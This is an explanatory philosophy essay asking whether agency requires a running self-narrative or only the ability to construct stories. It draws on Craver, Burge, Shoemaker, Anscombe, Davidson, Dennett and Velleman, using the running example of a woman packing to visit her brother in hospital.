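# Does an agent need a running account of itself, or only the ability to construct stories?

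## What do "agency", "story" and "running account" mean here?

Agency is the capacity to act. A stone rolling downhill lacks it, but a person falling off a ladder still has it, even though she isn't using it. Philosophers of action try to explain this difference. Since the 1980s, several philosophers, including Alasdair MacIntyre, Charles Taylor and Marya Schechtman, have argued that people understand themselves, or are the selves they are, partly through narrative. This raises the question of whether a being could act without any narrative about itself. It is hard to answer because "narrative" can mean a story someone makes up, the story of a life, or simply knowing what one is doing, and a good argument about one of these may be a bad argument about another.

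A woman is packing a bag. She has put in four shirts and is holding a phone charger when a neighbour asks what she is doing and why. She answers at once that she is packing for Leeds, because her brother has an operation on Thursday and she wants to be there when he wakes up. The neighbour then points through the window at a stranger who is also packing a suitcase, and asks her to make up a story about him. She says that he has embezzled from a dental practice and that his night ferry leaves at eleven.

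When she invents the embezzler, she is using *story construction*, the ability to put together a coherent sequence of events about anyone, whether the events are fictional, past or future. Her answer about Leeds draws on a *running account* (also called a "running self-narrative"), which is an agent's continually updated grasp of who it is, what it is doing now and why. The two are easy to confuse because both come out as a few connected sentences with a character and a goal. But the tale is no worse if the man across the street is really off to a conference, whereas her answer about Leeds is wrong if she is packing for some other reason. The running account also guides what she does when nobody is asking. It is why she packs the charger, and why she would put the shirts back if her brother rang to say that the operation was off. In 2012 the philosopher Carl Craver, citing Tyler Burge, drew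 this distinction between telling a good story and keeping track of one's own reasons.

She may also have a *life story*, an account of her whole life or a long stretch of it. Perhaps she is the eldest child who turns up whenever someone is ill. The trip to Leeds would fit that story well, but she can know that she is packing for Leeds without consulting the story or even having one. Galen Strawson, a prominent critic of narrative theories, reports having "no sense of my life as a narrative with form" (quoted in Ward, 2019, *Moving Stories*). His remark is about the life story, and presumably he still knows why he is packing when he packs.

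Philosophers disagree about how much structure a sequence of events needs to be a story. *The Author, Not the Tale* (Rau 2016), a doctoral thesis on memory and the self, uses the philosopher Peter Goldie's definition. For Goldie, a narrative presents events from a perspective, rather than just listing them, and gives them coherence, meaning, and evaluative and emotional import, all of which can vary in degree. Ward explains that David Velleman requires more of a story: its beginning must arouse an emotion, its middle complicate it and its end resolve it. The embezzler example meets both definitions, while "Packing for Leeds, operation on Thursday" meets at most Goldie's, and only barely.

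Loosening the definition of narrative can make it trivially true that life is full of narratives. Strawson's example is making coffee, which would count as a narrative if thinking ahead and doing things in the right order were enough. The term "running self-narrative" is open to this objection because it suggests a plot, while the definition requires only a who, a what and a why. So an argument that agents need a running account does not show that they need a plot, and people who can live well without plots may still need to know what they are doing.

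### The grades of agency

Agency comes in grades, and the woman with the bag shows several of them at once. Whether agency needs an account of oneself is a different question for each grade.

When her hand goes round the lamp to reach the charger, that is *goal-directed movement*. Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022), describes an agent with a goal as trying to get round obstacles, persisting through some interference, and stopping once it has what it was after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action gives the examples of ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird, which act in a sense in which a fire does not. The encyclopedia's *Agency* entry describes a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues that even bacteria are agents, because they regulate their interactions with their surroundings to keep themselves in existence. It would be odd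 to say that a bacterium understands who it is, and odder to say that it can construct stories. If this is all that "agency" means, the case that an agent needs either ability looks hopeless.

*Acting for reasons* is more demanding. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson both held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which combines a goal with a view of how to reach it. For example, the woman wants a working phone in Leeds and believes that the charger will give her one. They also held that the same event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. If the zip wakes the baby next door, the woman has closed the bag intentionally and woken the baby unintentionally. Her running account covers what she does under descriptions like "closing the bag" and may leave out descriptions like "waking the baby".

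Philosophers disagree about whether acting for a reason includes knowing the reason. Ferrero points out that a dog chasing someone may have reasons for the chase without being aware of them as reasons, so it would make no sense to ask the dog for a justification. On the standard theory, which descends from Davidson, an action is intentional when the right desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way, and the agent doesn't also have to know which ones they were. For Anscombe, as Ward sets out her view, an agent's knowledge of her own voluntary actions differs in kind from her knowledge of what merely happens to her. She learns that her stomach is rumbling by observing it, but she knows without observation that she is going to the kitchen for a snack. Someone who follows Anscombe has therefore already built much of the "what" of a running account into acting, while someone who follows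 Davidson has not. The two may then disagree about whether agents need a running account only because they mean different things by acting.

*Acting on plans* is agency that extends over time. The woman decided last night to go to Leeds, and her packing tonight depends on that decision having lasted. Many philosophers now follow Michael Bratman in treating an intention as a distinct state that guides later reasoning and conduct and cannot be reduced to a desire plus a belief. For this grade of agency, something has to last from last night until now, and the bare intention to go to Leeds might be enough. Or she might also need to retain that the intention is hers and why she formed it, since without the reason she would not know to drop the plan when the operation is cancelled.

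*Morally responsible action* involves other people. If the woman had promised to mind the neighbour's children on Thursday, the neighbour could fairly demand a justification. In Ferrero's account of this practice, a person who cannot offer some plausible reason should stop what she is doing, or answer for it if it is too late to stop. It is less clear whether she must give the reason that actually moved her or only a good reason when asked, which a fluent storyteller could produce. If she must give the actual reason, fluency could be a danger, because people sometimes *confabulate*, which means they give a sincere but ill-grounded account of their past or their reasons.

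These grades of agency raise two difficulties. The first is one of definition. Ferrero calls the human kind "full-blooded agency" and includes among its features a distinctive knowledge of what one is doing and why. Defining agency that way makes something very like a running account necessary by definition, so it teaches us little. It also leaves open what form this knowledge has to take and how much agency remains when it is lost. The second difficulty is how the grades relate to each other. On an additive view, human agency is animal agency plus extra capacities. On a transformative view, the extra capacities change the existing ones, so that a human reaching for a charger is doing a different kind of thing from a cat reaching for a bird. If the cat needs no account of itself, the additive view implies that the reaching part of what the woman does needs none either, but this does not follow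 on the transformative view.

### What "required" could mean

Philosophers have had to sort out a similar ambiguity about personal autonomy. Some feminist philosophers hold that relationships with other people are essential to being autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Andrea Westlund's reply that most traditional theories can agree, as long as relationships are only a causal condition for developing and keeping autonomy. Those theories conflict with the claim that relating to others is part of what autonomy is.

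An agent might likewise need a running account of itself in any of three senses. The account might be *part of what agency is*, as having a plan is part of acting on a plan. It might be *causally needed to have agency*, as a blood supply to the brain is. Blood isn't part of the definition of acting, but the packing stops without it. Or an agent might need the account *only to acquire agency*, as a child may need stabilisers to learn to ride a bicycle but not to keep riding afterwards.

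Each of these claims requires different evidence. A constitutive claim covers every possible agent, including machines, so one coherent description of an agent without a running account would refute it. A causal claim may be true only of human brains, and only real cases bear on it. An adult who lost the capacity for a running account through brain injury but still acted for reasons would count against both claims, at that grade of agency. That case wouldn't count against the claim about acquisition, because the adult had decades of ordinary life in which to learn before the injury. Testing that claim requires people who never had the capacity.

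### How explicit an account must be

Whether an account has to be in words is disputed. Goldie allows for "narrative thinking", which has the structure of a story but need not be told. Some clinical evidence supports separating narrative from language. Rau summarises a 2003 review by the psychologists David Rubin and Daniel Greenberg, who distinguish the language system, which handles sounds, grammar and meaning up to the level of the sentence, from "narrative reasoning", which handles structure above that level. Many people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, struggle to find words but still tell what happened in an intelligible order. This evidence concerns stories rather than running accounts, but it makes it risky to assume that a person who cannot say what she is doing does not know what she is doing.

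A parallel dispute concerns consciousness. People often drive or improvise jazz without deliberating, and some philosophers conclude that such skilled activity needs no mental representation at all. Defenders of the standard theory reply that it never required agents to go through their reasons consciously, and that the driver's skill usually serves a longer-term goal, such as getting home. Schechtman defends narrative in a similar way. As Rau presents her theory, a person's self-narrative is "largely implicit and automatic", but the person must be able to put the relevant part into words when needed. The woman with the charger meets that condition when she answers her neighbour.

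Allowing the story to be implicit creates a problem, which Jongepier (2016) presents as a dilemma in *Towards a constitutive account of implicit narrativity*. If everyone must have an explicit story of themselves, the theory is chauvinistic towards people like Strawson, who find no such story. If the story may be wholly implicit, the theory risks becoming trivial. Jongepier responds by treating implicit narrativity as a condition that makes certain experiences possible. Ward prefers Velleman's emotional criterion, because a person's choices might aim at resolving an emotional arc without her noticing it. For the running account, a simpler remedy is to say what an agent without one would fail to do, since an implicit account that made no such difference would not be worth arguing about. Such an agent would be unable to resume her packing after an interruption, or would carry on with it after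 the reason for it had gone.

How complete the account must be is also unsettled. Nobody keeps track of everything, and a chain of reasons can run from the charger to the phone to the brother to what one owes one's family, with no obvious place to stop. The "who" can also include more or less. The minimal version is *de se* thought, which is thought about oneself as oneself, the kind one expresses with "I". A woman who sees herself packing in a mirror, but doesn't realise that she is the woman she sees, knows that somebody is packing but lacks the *de se* thought that she is. The fullest version includes a name, a family and a history. A person could lose much of the fullest version and keep the minimal one, and the argument depends heavily on which of them agency is supposed to need.

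### Kinds of memory

Much of the evidence comes from people with damaged memories, and memory takes several forms. *Working memory* holds a small amount of information for a few seconds while one uses it, such as the fact that the charger is the next thing to go in. *Episodic memory* is memory of particular events as one experienced them, such as the woman's memory of her brother's voice on the phone last night and of where she was standing. *Semantic memory* is memory for facts, including facts about oneself, without re-experiencing any event. The woman knows that her brother lives in Leeds, and would still know it if she forgot every visit. A person with *episodic amnesia* has lost episodic memory, or never developed it, but retains much other knowledge and reasoning ability. Burge added a philosophical rather than clinical category, *preservative memory*, which carries an earlier thought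 and its warrant forward without making the thought itself a topic.

Someone with episodic amnesia may still have a running account. The woman could answer her neighbour without reliving the phone call, as long as she could still get the facts about the operation from somewhere. Whether a person with amnesia can still get such facts, and for how long, has to be investigated in each case.

To show that two abilities are distinct, researchers look for a *dissociation*, a case in which one is lost and the other kept. A dissociation is *double* when each can be lost alone. Rubin and Greenberg's review gives the example of language and narrative reasoning. Aphasia can disrupt sentences while leaving the order of a story intact, and people with damage to the right side of the brain can have trouble following long stretches of speech, drawing inferences from stories and retelling them. A double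 dissociation is stronger evidence than a single one, which might only mean that one task was harder than the other. The packing case is a small everyday hint of one half of the pattern. After the neighbour has gone, the woman may look at the charger in her hand and briefly have no idea what she was doing with it, though she could still have told the neighbour whether the embezzler took the cat.

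### Three answers

One view is that an agent needs a running account of itself, meaning a continually updated story about itself. Velleman has developed this view into a theory of what acting is. A second view is that a general ability to understand and construct stories is enough for agency. A third is that agency requires neither.

These answers conflict less than they seem to if their defenders mean different grades of agency. In *Storytelling agents*, Hardt (2018) argues that narrative understanding makes agency possible when it lets people see their present situation in a larger context where some actions make sense and others do not. Hardt adds that stories explicitly about ourselves also let us plan and act on our plans. A defender of the running account could accept much of this as a description of the woman's decision to go to Leeds on Thursday, but still disagree with Hardt about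 whether she needs a story about herself to have a reason to reach for the charger.

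## Where does the distinction come from, and what did Burge argue?

The distinction between telling a good story and keeping track of one's own reasons comes from a paper about people with amnesia, Craver's *A preliminary case for amnesic selves* (2012). The paper argues against the *episodic necessity hypothesis*, which holds that episodic memory is necessary for being a self, a person or an agent.

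The hypothesis is several claims, because "self", "person" and "agent" mean different things. Roughly, a self is a subject who can think of herself as "I", a person is someone with a certain moral and legal standing, and an agent is someone who acts. If a patient with no episodic memory plainly acts for reasons, the claim about agents is false for that grade of agency. Someone who thinks that a person must have a remembered past could accept this and still deny that the patient is a person.

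The answer matters for how people treat those with amnesia. A head injury can destroy a man's episodic memory. If the hypothesis is true, he is then no longer a person or an agent, even if he talks, jokes and knows his wife. His signature on a consent form would not be an agent's consent, and it would make no sense to blame him for a lie. If the hypothesis is false, treating him this way is a serious wrong. People can also expect too much of him, for example by holding him to an agreement he has no way of keeping track of.

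Craver doubted that earlier studies, which asked people with amnesia to tell and invent stories, could show whether these people have what narrative theorists think a self or an agent needs. He distinguished being able to tell a good story from keeping a running account of who one is, what one is doing and why, citing Burge's article "Memory and Persons" (2003), and called for new tests. The existing tests are not enough because a psychologist can score a story for detail and coherence without knowing anything about the teller, but to score a running account she needs to know independently what the person is doing and why.

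### Burge on memory and first-person states

Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, has spent much of his career studying what human minds share with those of other animals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* entry, he begins "Memory and Persons" by separating three forms of memory. *Experiential memory* is close to episodic memory, and *substantive content memory* is close to semantic memory. *Purely preservative memory* keeps an earlier thought available for later use, along with one's attitude to it and one's warrant for it (whatever makes it reasonable to rely on). In *Cognition Through Understanding*, a review of Burge's 2013 essay collection of the same name, Colomina adds that purely preservative memory introduces no new content.

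Preservative memory is easy to overlook because it rarely feels like remembering. Someone adding up a long bill uses the subtotal from the top half while working on the bottom half, without reliving the calculation or thinking "I recall that the subtotal was 46".

Burge held that memory is "integral to being a person", which sounds like the hypothesis that Craver attacked. But Burge's argument relies on preservative memory, and someone who loses episodic memory might keep a good deal of preservative memory. So one can agree with Burge that there are no persons without memory and with Craver that there are persons with episodic amnesia.

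The argument also relies on the *de se* state, a wider category than *de se* thought. In Burge's account, such a state marks a point of origin, as when an animal sees a tree as being over there from here. It is also constitutively connected to the animal's own perspective, needs and goals. A dog may remember not just where a bone is but where *its* bone is, and the second memory is what makes it cross the garden. Such states do not require the word "I" or any concept of a self.

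Burge argued that intentional action, perception and inference all depend on retaining *de se* elements in memory. People usually form an intention to act at one time and carry it out at another. Suppose the woman with the bag intends to be at her brother's bedside when he wakes up, and her cousin goes instead. Her brother has company, but her intention is unfulfilled, because she intended that *she* would be there. To fulfil the intention, or to notice that she hasn't, she has to retain the part of it that picks her out for as long as she has the intention.

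Burge pointed out that even perception, which happens in the present, needs memory, because a perceiver must be able to connect each moment's perceptions to the last moment's and to the standpoint from which she has them. When the woman walks round the bed, the bag looks larger and then smaller. To perceive one bag while she moves, she has to retain something about where she was.

Inference also takes time, so someone who reaches a conclusion relies on steps she took earlier. Burge argued that she can do this only if memory preserves those steps as her own, with their warrant unchanged. He applied this to practical reasoning, which ends in action, as well as to theoretical reasoning.

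### One inference, carried forward

The woman's reasoning about her journey might go like this:

1. On Tuesday night she forms an intention: "I am going to be with my brother when he wakes up on Thursday."
2. On Wednesday she looks at a timetable and forms a belief: "The 7.10 is the last train that will get me there in time."
3. At 6.40 on Thursday morning she concludes: "So I must leave now."

By Thursday she may have forgotten looking at the timetable, and this doesn't affect her reasoning. But she must still remember the content of the earlier steps, since she would be late if she misremembered 7.10 as 7.40. She must also have kept her attitudes to those steps, because the conclusion would not follow if she had only daydreamed about going or guessed at the train. She also needs the warrant the timetable gave her.

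Even if she keeps all of this, the inference fails if she loses track of whose steps they were. Suppose she retains from Tuesday only "someone is going to be with him". It no longer follows that she, rather than the cousin, should put her coat on. Or suppose she retains "the patient's sister is going to be with him" but has forgotten that she is the sister. She can repair the inference by learning "I am the sister", but that is another *de se* thought, so the inference still depends on a first-person element.

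The belief about the train has a similar problem. If she remembers only that someone concluded that the 7.10 is the last train, she has to ask who concluded it and whether they checked properly, which means acquiring the warrant again. If she had to do this for every step, including the steps of the checking, she could never finish any reasoning that takes time.

One might object that she could just write "7.10" on a card. People do rely on notes, and people with amnesia often rely on them heavily. Burge holds that we are entitled to accept what others tell us unless we have reason not to, and he once thought that testimony could preserve a warrant between people much as memory preserves it within one person. In *Cognition through Understanding*, another review of the 2013 collection, Begby describes how Burge came to think he had pressed this analogy too far, since the listener's warrant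 includes the fact that someone said something, and the listener needs her senses to find that out.

A card is like a message from somebody else, even if the woman wrote it herself. It is reasonable for her to act on it partly because she has just seen and understood it. She must then remember what it says, and that it is meant for her, until she reaches the coat hook. So notes can greatly shorten the time that preservative memory has to cover, but they can't eliminate it.

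### Quasi-memory and Shoemaker's reply

Burge wanted this argument to settle a question about personal identity, namely what makes someone the same person over time. Philosophers commonly read John Locke as answering that memory does. On this reading, the woman is the person who spoke to her brother on Tuesday because she remembers doing so. Joseph Butler objected that this is circular. Only the caller can genuinely remember making the call, so we can't say whether the woman's memory is genuine without already knowing whether she is the same person as the caller.

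Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, described a related feature of memory. If I remember a man shouting in a crowd, my memory may be perfect and I may still be wrong about which man it was. But if I have a full and accurate memory of shouting, I can't be wrong that I was the one who shouted. *Quasi-memory* is like memory but without this guarantee. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, explains that if I quasi-remember doing something, I can infer that somebody did it, but this leaves open whether it was me. If surgeons could copy the woman's memory of the phone call into a stranger's brain, the stranger would quasi-remember making the call. Shoemaker and Derek Parfit hoped to use quasi-memory to explain personal identity without circularity, since its definition doesn't mention identity.

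Burge replied that the circle comes back at a deeper level. His argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, has roughly these steps:

1. Only a creature with a representational mind could have quasi-memories.
2. Having a representational mind requires retaining *de se* elements over time, for the reasons given about action, perception and inference.
3. Retained *de se* elements presuppose that the same individual has lasted through that time.
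4. So anything that has quasi-memories already has genuine memory and identity over time, and quasi-memory cannot be what explains them.

The third step is the most open to question. The woman's reasoning about the train shows that she must treat Tuesday's intention as her own, but it is less obvious that she must strictly be the same person who formed it.

Sydney Shoemaker pressed this point in his 2009 reply, *Careers and quareers*, by imagining creatures psychologically like us, whom he called "Parfit people". At the age of twenty-one, each of them splits in two like an amoeba, and only one of the offshoots is allowed to survive. Since one person can't be two people, and neither offshoot has a better claim to be the original, it is natural to say that the original person ends at the split. Shoemaker called the combined lives of the original and the survivor a "quareer". It has the same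 psychological continuity as an ordinary human life, and beliefs keep their warrant across the split, although many of the survivor's apparent memories are only quasi-memories.

Burge's account implies that such creatures are impossible. Shoemaker answered that nothing Burge says about memory supports this. He argued that where Burge thinks *de se* attitudes are necessary, attitudes indexed to a quareer, which Shoemaker wrote as "*de se\**", would serve equally well. Suppose the woman is one of these creatures and splits on Wednesday night. On Thursday the survivor wakes up with the intention to be at the bedside and the belief about the 7.10, treats both as hers to act on, and leaves at 6.40. Her reasoning seems sound. Burge might say that the Tuesday intention was about someone who no longer exists, but that assumes the creature's intentions were *de se* in his sense, which Shoemaker disputes.

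Shoemaker also thought Butler could be answered without quasi-memory. On his view, a state counts as an intention or a memory partly because of what it typically causes later in the same subject, and a subject's persistence consists partly in its states continuing to have such effects. Mental states and the persistence of their owners might therefore be defined together in a "package deal", as the rules of chess define check and the king together. Burge responded in "De Se Preservation and Personal Identity", which UCLA's *Tyler Burge* page lists among the essays in the 2013 collection.

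If Shoemaker is right, Burge has not shown that psychological theories of personal identity are circular. But Shoemaker's reply leaves in place the part of the argument that bears on agency, because a *de se\** attitude still ties an earlier intention to whoever now has to carry it out. The two philosophers disagree about whether this tie must link one person to herself or may link two people in the same quareer, but the woman can catch her train on either view. Without the tie, she could catch it only by luck, because nothing on Thursday would mark Tuesday's intention as one for her to carry out.

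### Reasons and the concept "I"

Burge's earlier paper "Reason and the First Person" (1998) concerns the concept "I", which is more sophisticated than a dog's grasp of its bone. Descartes inferred that he existed from the fact that he was thinking. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century physicist and aphorist, suspected that this went too far and that we are entitled to say only that thinking is going on. On this view, the word "I" is a practical convenience. Burge argued that nobody can fully understand what reasoning is without the concept "I".

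In the encyclopedia's summary, Burge thinks that all of a thinker's reasons are "reasons-to", meaning reasons for her to change or maintain her beliefs or actions. So someone who could grade arguments perfectly, but had no idea that a bad grade was a reason to stop believing the conclusion, would not fully understand reasons. Burge added that a reason must sometimes have this force immediately. If a thinker always needed a further reason to act on the reasons she recognised, she would need another to act on that one, and so on, and she would never change her mind.

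But reasons have this immediate force only on one's own attitudes. Suppose the woman discovers that the hospital's letter giving Thursday as the date is from last year. This immediately gives her a reason to drop her own belief that the operation is on Thursday. If her neighbour holds the same belief, she can tell him about the letter, but she cannot drop the belief for him. Now suppose she finds an old notebook and reads "Operation Thursday, as per letter", without recognising her own writing. She may conclude that whoever wrote this was careless, and go on packing for Thursday. Her evaluation is correct and applies to her, but it has no immediate effect until she realises that she is the careless person. Burge concluded that a thinker needs the concept "I" to understand this difference, and so to understand reasons fully.

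Burge made this a condition on fully understanding reasons, not on having them. He thinks some animals probably have reasons for some of their perceptual beliefs, although they cannot reflect on those reasons. So the 2003 argument applies much more widely than the 1998 argument, which applies to people who evaluate their own reasoning.

### Is the running account Burge's idea?

The encyclopedia does not mention narrative when it describes either argument, and the talk of a running account of who one is, what one is doing and why appears to be Craver's own. It is worth checking how much of that account Burge's argument would support.

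Burge requires only a minimal "who". A *de se* marker picks out the agent without describing her, so the woman could forget her name, her job and her whole childhood and still retain the intention that *she* catch the 7.10. The "what" is easier to find in Burge, since an intention that lasts until Thursday includes what she is going to do. The "why" is harder to find, because preservative memory can keep the warrant for an earlier step without the agent being able to state it. Begby explains that Burge distinguishes *justification*, which epistemologists have traditionally tied to being able to cite reasons, from *entitlement*, which a subject can have just by using well-functioning capacities such as perception and memory. Children and animals can have entitlements without having the concept of a reason. The woman might likewise be entitled to rely on the 7.10 on Thursday morning but be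 unable to tell her neighbour how she knows about it.

The dog example shows that the two requirements are very different. The dog remembers where its bone is and goes back because it wants the bone. That may be all that Burge's argument from intentional action requires. But one remembered location and one want hardly make a story, even on Goldie's fairly loose definition of narrative.

Requiring more would also be out of character for Burge. According to the encyclopedia, he has long resisted "hyper-intellectualization", which includes the habit of using the intentional actions of adult language-users as the model for what animals need in order to act. He comes closest to Craver's wording in his lectures "Self and Self-Understanding", published in 2011, where he argues that being subject to the norms of critical reasoning and morality requires authoritative knowledge of one's own mind, including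 a certain kind of self-understanding. This is closer to knowing what one is doing and why, but it concerns the higher grades of agency, and one can know one's beliefs and intentions without arranging them into a sequence of events.

Burge's argument helps explain why Craver's distinction is real. Suppose the woman loses Tuesday's intention altogether and finds herself in the bedroom on Wednesday night with a half-packed bag. She sees four shirts, a charger and the hospital's letter on the bed, and works out that she must be going to see her brother. Her account is coherent and about herself, and it may be true. But she inferred it from evidence that her neighbour could have used to reach the same conclusion, whereas before the lapse her answer came from the intention she was acting on.

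Storytelling also uses preservative memory. When the woman invents the embezzler, she has to retain the part about the dental practice to get him to the ferry. So a patient who tells a coherent story has shown that she can carry thoughts forward for at least as long as the story lasts, but not that those thoughts include her own intentions and her reasons for them.

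## Why might an agent need a running account of itself?

The strongest argument that an agent needs a running account of itself comes from Anscombe and has little to do with stories. Anscombe thought that people act intentionally when a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to what they are doing. Suppose the woman with the bag is tapping her foot as she packs, and her neighbour asks her why. If she answers that she wasn't aware of it, an example the philosopher Markus Kneer uses, she has shown that the question doesn't apply, and so that she wasn't tapping intentionally. If she answers "no particular reason", the question does apply, because she knew she was tapping but had no further purpose.

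To act intentionally, an agent may need a running account of what she is doing, more than of why she is doing it. Kirley (2022) formulates the requirement in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*: necessarily, an agent is doing something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it. According to Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, Anscombe thought that the agent has this knowledge "without observation" and that it differs in kind from what other people know about her action. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, illustrates the difference with the word "notice". People notice that they are crossing their legs or tapping a foot to the beat. But a woman climbing a tree to save a cat doesn't notice that she is saving a cat, although onlookers may.

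If Anscombe was right, the "what" is a constitutive requirement for any agent that acts for reasons.

### The carbon copier

Davidson produced the best-known counterexample to Anscombe's claim. A man presses hard as he writes on a stack of carbon paper, trying to make ten legible copies. He doesn't know, or even believe, that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if all ten copies come out legible, the man has made them intentionally, even though he didn't know he was doing so. According to Kneer, this case is the main reason philosophers have almost universally rejected the claim.

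Those who still defend the claim can deny that the man makes ten copies intentionally. His success may be too uncertain to count as intentional, just as a person who buys a lottery ticket hoping to win doesn't win intentionally. Or they can say that he does know what he is doing. "She is crossing the road" can be true of someone who never reaches the other side. Similarly, "he is making ten copies" may be true, and the man may know it, before it is settled whether he will end up with ten.

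The better answer depends on details that Davidson left out. If the man has one stack of paper and no way to check it, he looks more like the lottery player. If he can lift the sheets, find that the tenth is blank and start again, pressing harder, he is clearly making ten copies intentionally, but it is also much harder to say that he doesn't know what he is doing. Özaltun, in *What is the moral of Davidson's carbon copier?* (2022), accepts that the case is a forceful challenge but argues that Anscombe's thesis is worth keeping.

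Shepherd and Carter think the thesis is false but that the copier case is a poor way to show it. They offer a new case that properly accounts for the agent's control over the action, and they conclude that no strong version of the thesis is true. They also reject the reply that their case counts only against a thesis about ordinary, "contemplative" knowledge, and not against one about Anscombe's practical knowledge.

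Davidson's case is compatible with a weaker requirement. Perhaps an agent has to know what she is doing under at least one description, though not under every description that fits her intention. The copier doesn't know that he is making ten legible copies, but he knows that he is writing, pressing hard and trying to make ten. If he knew none of this, because he was sleepwalking, say, it would be hard to maintain that he was copying intentionally. Similarly, the woman walking to the station on Thursday may not know that she is catching the 7.10, since the railway may have cancelled it, but she knows that she is walking to the station to catch it.

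Some philosophers have used Burge's idea of entitlement to explain how she could know this without observing it. Burge argued that people who reason critically must have access to their own judgements in order to revise them, and so are entitled to their beliefs about those judgements. As Lam explains, Lucy O'Brien extended this to action, arguing that people can't guide what they do by deliberation unless they can think of it as one choice among others. Yannig Luthra added that a rule, such as one requiring your heart to beat eighty times a minute, can't apply to you if you could never have grounds for believing that you were complying. Since the norms of practical reasoning do apply to people, Luthra argued, people must be entitled to believe that they are doing what they are intentionally doing.

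Lam objects that this is neither a proper proof nor a proper explanation. A proof can show that something is true without explaining it. If Joel would certainly have contacted his friend were he alive, his silence may prove that he is dead, but it doesn't explain how he died. Similarly, an argument that agents must have knowledge of their actions might not explain where that knowledge comes from.

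On Sarah Paul's more down-to-earth view, an agent remembers what she decided to do and infers, partly from what she knows about her own reliability, that she is now doing it. If Paul is right, a woman with a damaged memory who forgets her decision has lost her usual way of knowing what she is doing, whereas on Anscombe's view she may keep this knowledge for as long as she keeps acting on the intention.

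Someone could know what they are doing, as Anscombe requires, without telling any story. A further argument is needed to show that they must also have a self-narrative.

### Dennett's storytelling machine

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, gave stories a much larger role. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, he compared the self to a chair's centre of gravity, which is not one of the chair's atoms and has no mass or colour, but helps us predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett called the centre of gravity a "theorist's fiction". He thought the self was also a useful fiction, around which we organise our interpretation of what a person does. This fiction comes from the person's autobiography, in which the self is the main character.

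Fictional things have only the properties their stories give them or allow us to infer. We can infer that Sherlock Holmes had two nostrils, but there is no fact about whether he had a mole on his left shoulder blade. Dennett thought selves were indefinite in a similar way, except that people are still writing their own stories. If readers asked John Updike about the youth of his character Rabbit Angstrom, he could make up the answer in another novel. Selves likewise become more definite as people respond to events and rethink their pasts.

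Dennett suggested that a brain produces the story of a self without being a self. A natural objection is that only a real self can invent a fictional one, as Melville invented Ishmael. Dennett replied by comparing the brain to a computer that writes novels but isn't conscious and doesn't know what it is doing. It prints a novel that begins "Call me Gilbert". He then imagined the computer with wheels and a television eye, and Gilbert's adventures matching the robot's. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, someone soon hits Gilbert with a bat in the novel. When the robot gets stuck in a closet, it calls for help, and whoever lets it out receives a thank-you note with love from Gilbert.

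He didn't think this made the self unreal in every sense. In *Artifactual selves* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, he distinguished illusions from abstractions and classed the self as an abstraction, like the equator, dollars and software.

Dennett's picture supports the view that a self needs a story, but not that an agent does. The robot would roll from room to room just as well with its printer switched off. But some of Dennett's remarks about talking to oneself suggest a more active role for the story. He speculated that our ancestors were in the habit of asking for help aloud, and that one of them once asked when nobody was there, heard his own question and found he could answer it. On this account, speaking connected two parts of his brain that had no better link.

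Dennett cited patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. Such a patient may feel a pencil with the left hand but be unable to name it, because the information doesn't reach the hemisphere that controls speech. Some patients pressed the point into the palm. Pain signals reach both hemispheres, so the patients could then start guessing what the object was. In both examples, a person's action changes what they can do next. If telling a story about oneself can also do this, the story does more than record what happened.

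### Velleman's loop

This is the starting point of "The Self as Narrator", a 2005 essay in Velleman's *Self to Self* (2020). Velleman accepted most of Dennett's picture but thought he had missed something about the robot. If it can report that it is stuck in the closet, it should also be able to announce, "I'm going into the closet, don't lock the door", and then go in. Its story would then guide its behaviour as well as describe it.

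Velleman thought Dennett needed this second direction to make sense of his own examples. Dennett compared the brain to a termite colony, where many small systems do their own work with no one in charge. He also discussed patients with what psychiatrists then called multiple personality disorder, and suggested that each personality was a character in a story. But reports of these patients describe changes in gait, posture and handwriting as well as in what they say. Velleman asked why, if no one is in charge, a patient doesn't walk like one character while telling the story of another. He answered that she tends to act out whatever story she is telling.

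The same thing happens on a small scale all day long. Suppose that on Wednesday night the woman is standing over her half-packed bag:

1. Two motives pull on her. She wants to be ready for an early start, and she wants to go to bed. Neither is much stronger than the other.
2. She takes stock. It is half past ten, she is tired, and she is worried about missing the train.
3. She considers which next step would make sense. Given how worried she is, she would find it easier to explain finishing the bag than leaving it.
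4. She tells herself, "I'm finishing this bag." This isn't true yet, because she is still just standing there.
5. She also has a standing inclination to keep what she does in line with what she says she is doing. This now adds its weight to her worry about the train and tips the balance.
6. She picks up the charger. What she said is now true, partly because she said it.
7. Her account of the evening now includes finishing the bag. If she wandered off to watch television, she would have some explaining to do.

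A football commentator can't do this, since saying "he shoots" doesn't make the player shoot. Velleman thought this difference turns commentary into practical reasoning. At the fourth step, the woman could truly say either "I'm finishing this bag" or "I'm going to bed", because whichever she said would come true. The facts don't settle which to say, so she has to choose. She looks at her circumstances and motives and asks which action they would best explain. But anyone would also call her brother's operation and the early train her reasons for packing. So in choosing how her account continues, she is deciding what to do for reasons.

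Velleman says that an action makes sense, in the first place, when the agent's motives would causally explain it. For example, it makes sense for a frightened robot to break down the closet door, but not to announce that it is frightened and then back up its hard disk. Velleman defines it this way because his theory would be circular if an action made sense only because the agent had a reason for it, and she had a reason for it only because it made sense.

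What someone says she is doing doesn't always determine what she does. If the woman were exhausted, she might say "I'm finishing this bag" and go to bed anyway, which Velleman counts as weakness of will. If she were frantic about the train, she would pack no matter what she said. Saying what she will do gives her a choice only when her motives are fairly evenly matched. Within that range, Velleman thought, people can make up their roles and still tell the truth, because the role they play is that of someone who makes up a role and acts it out.

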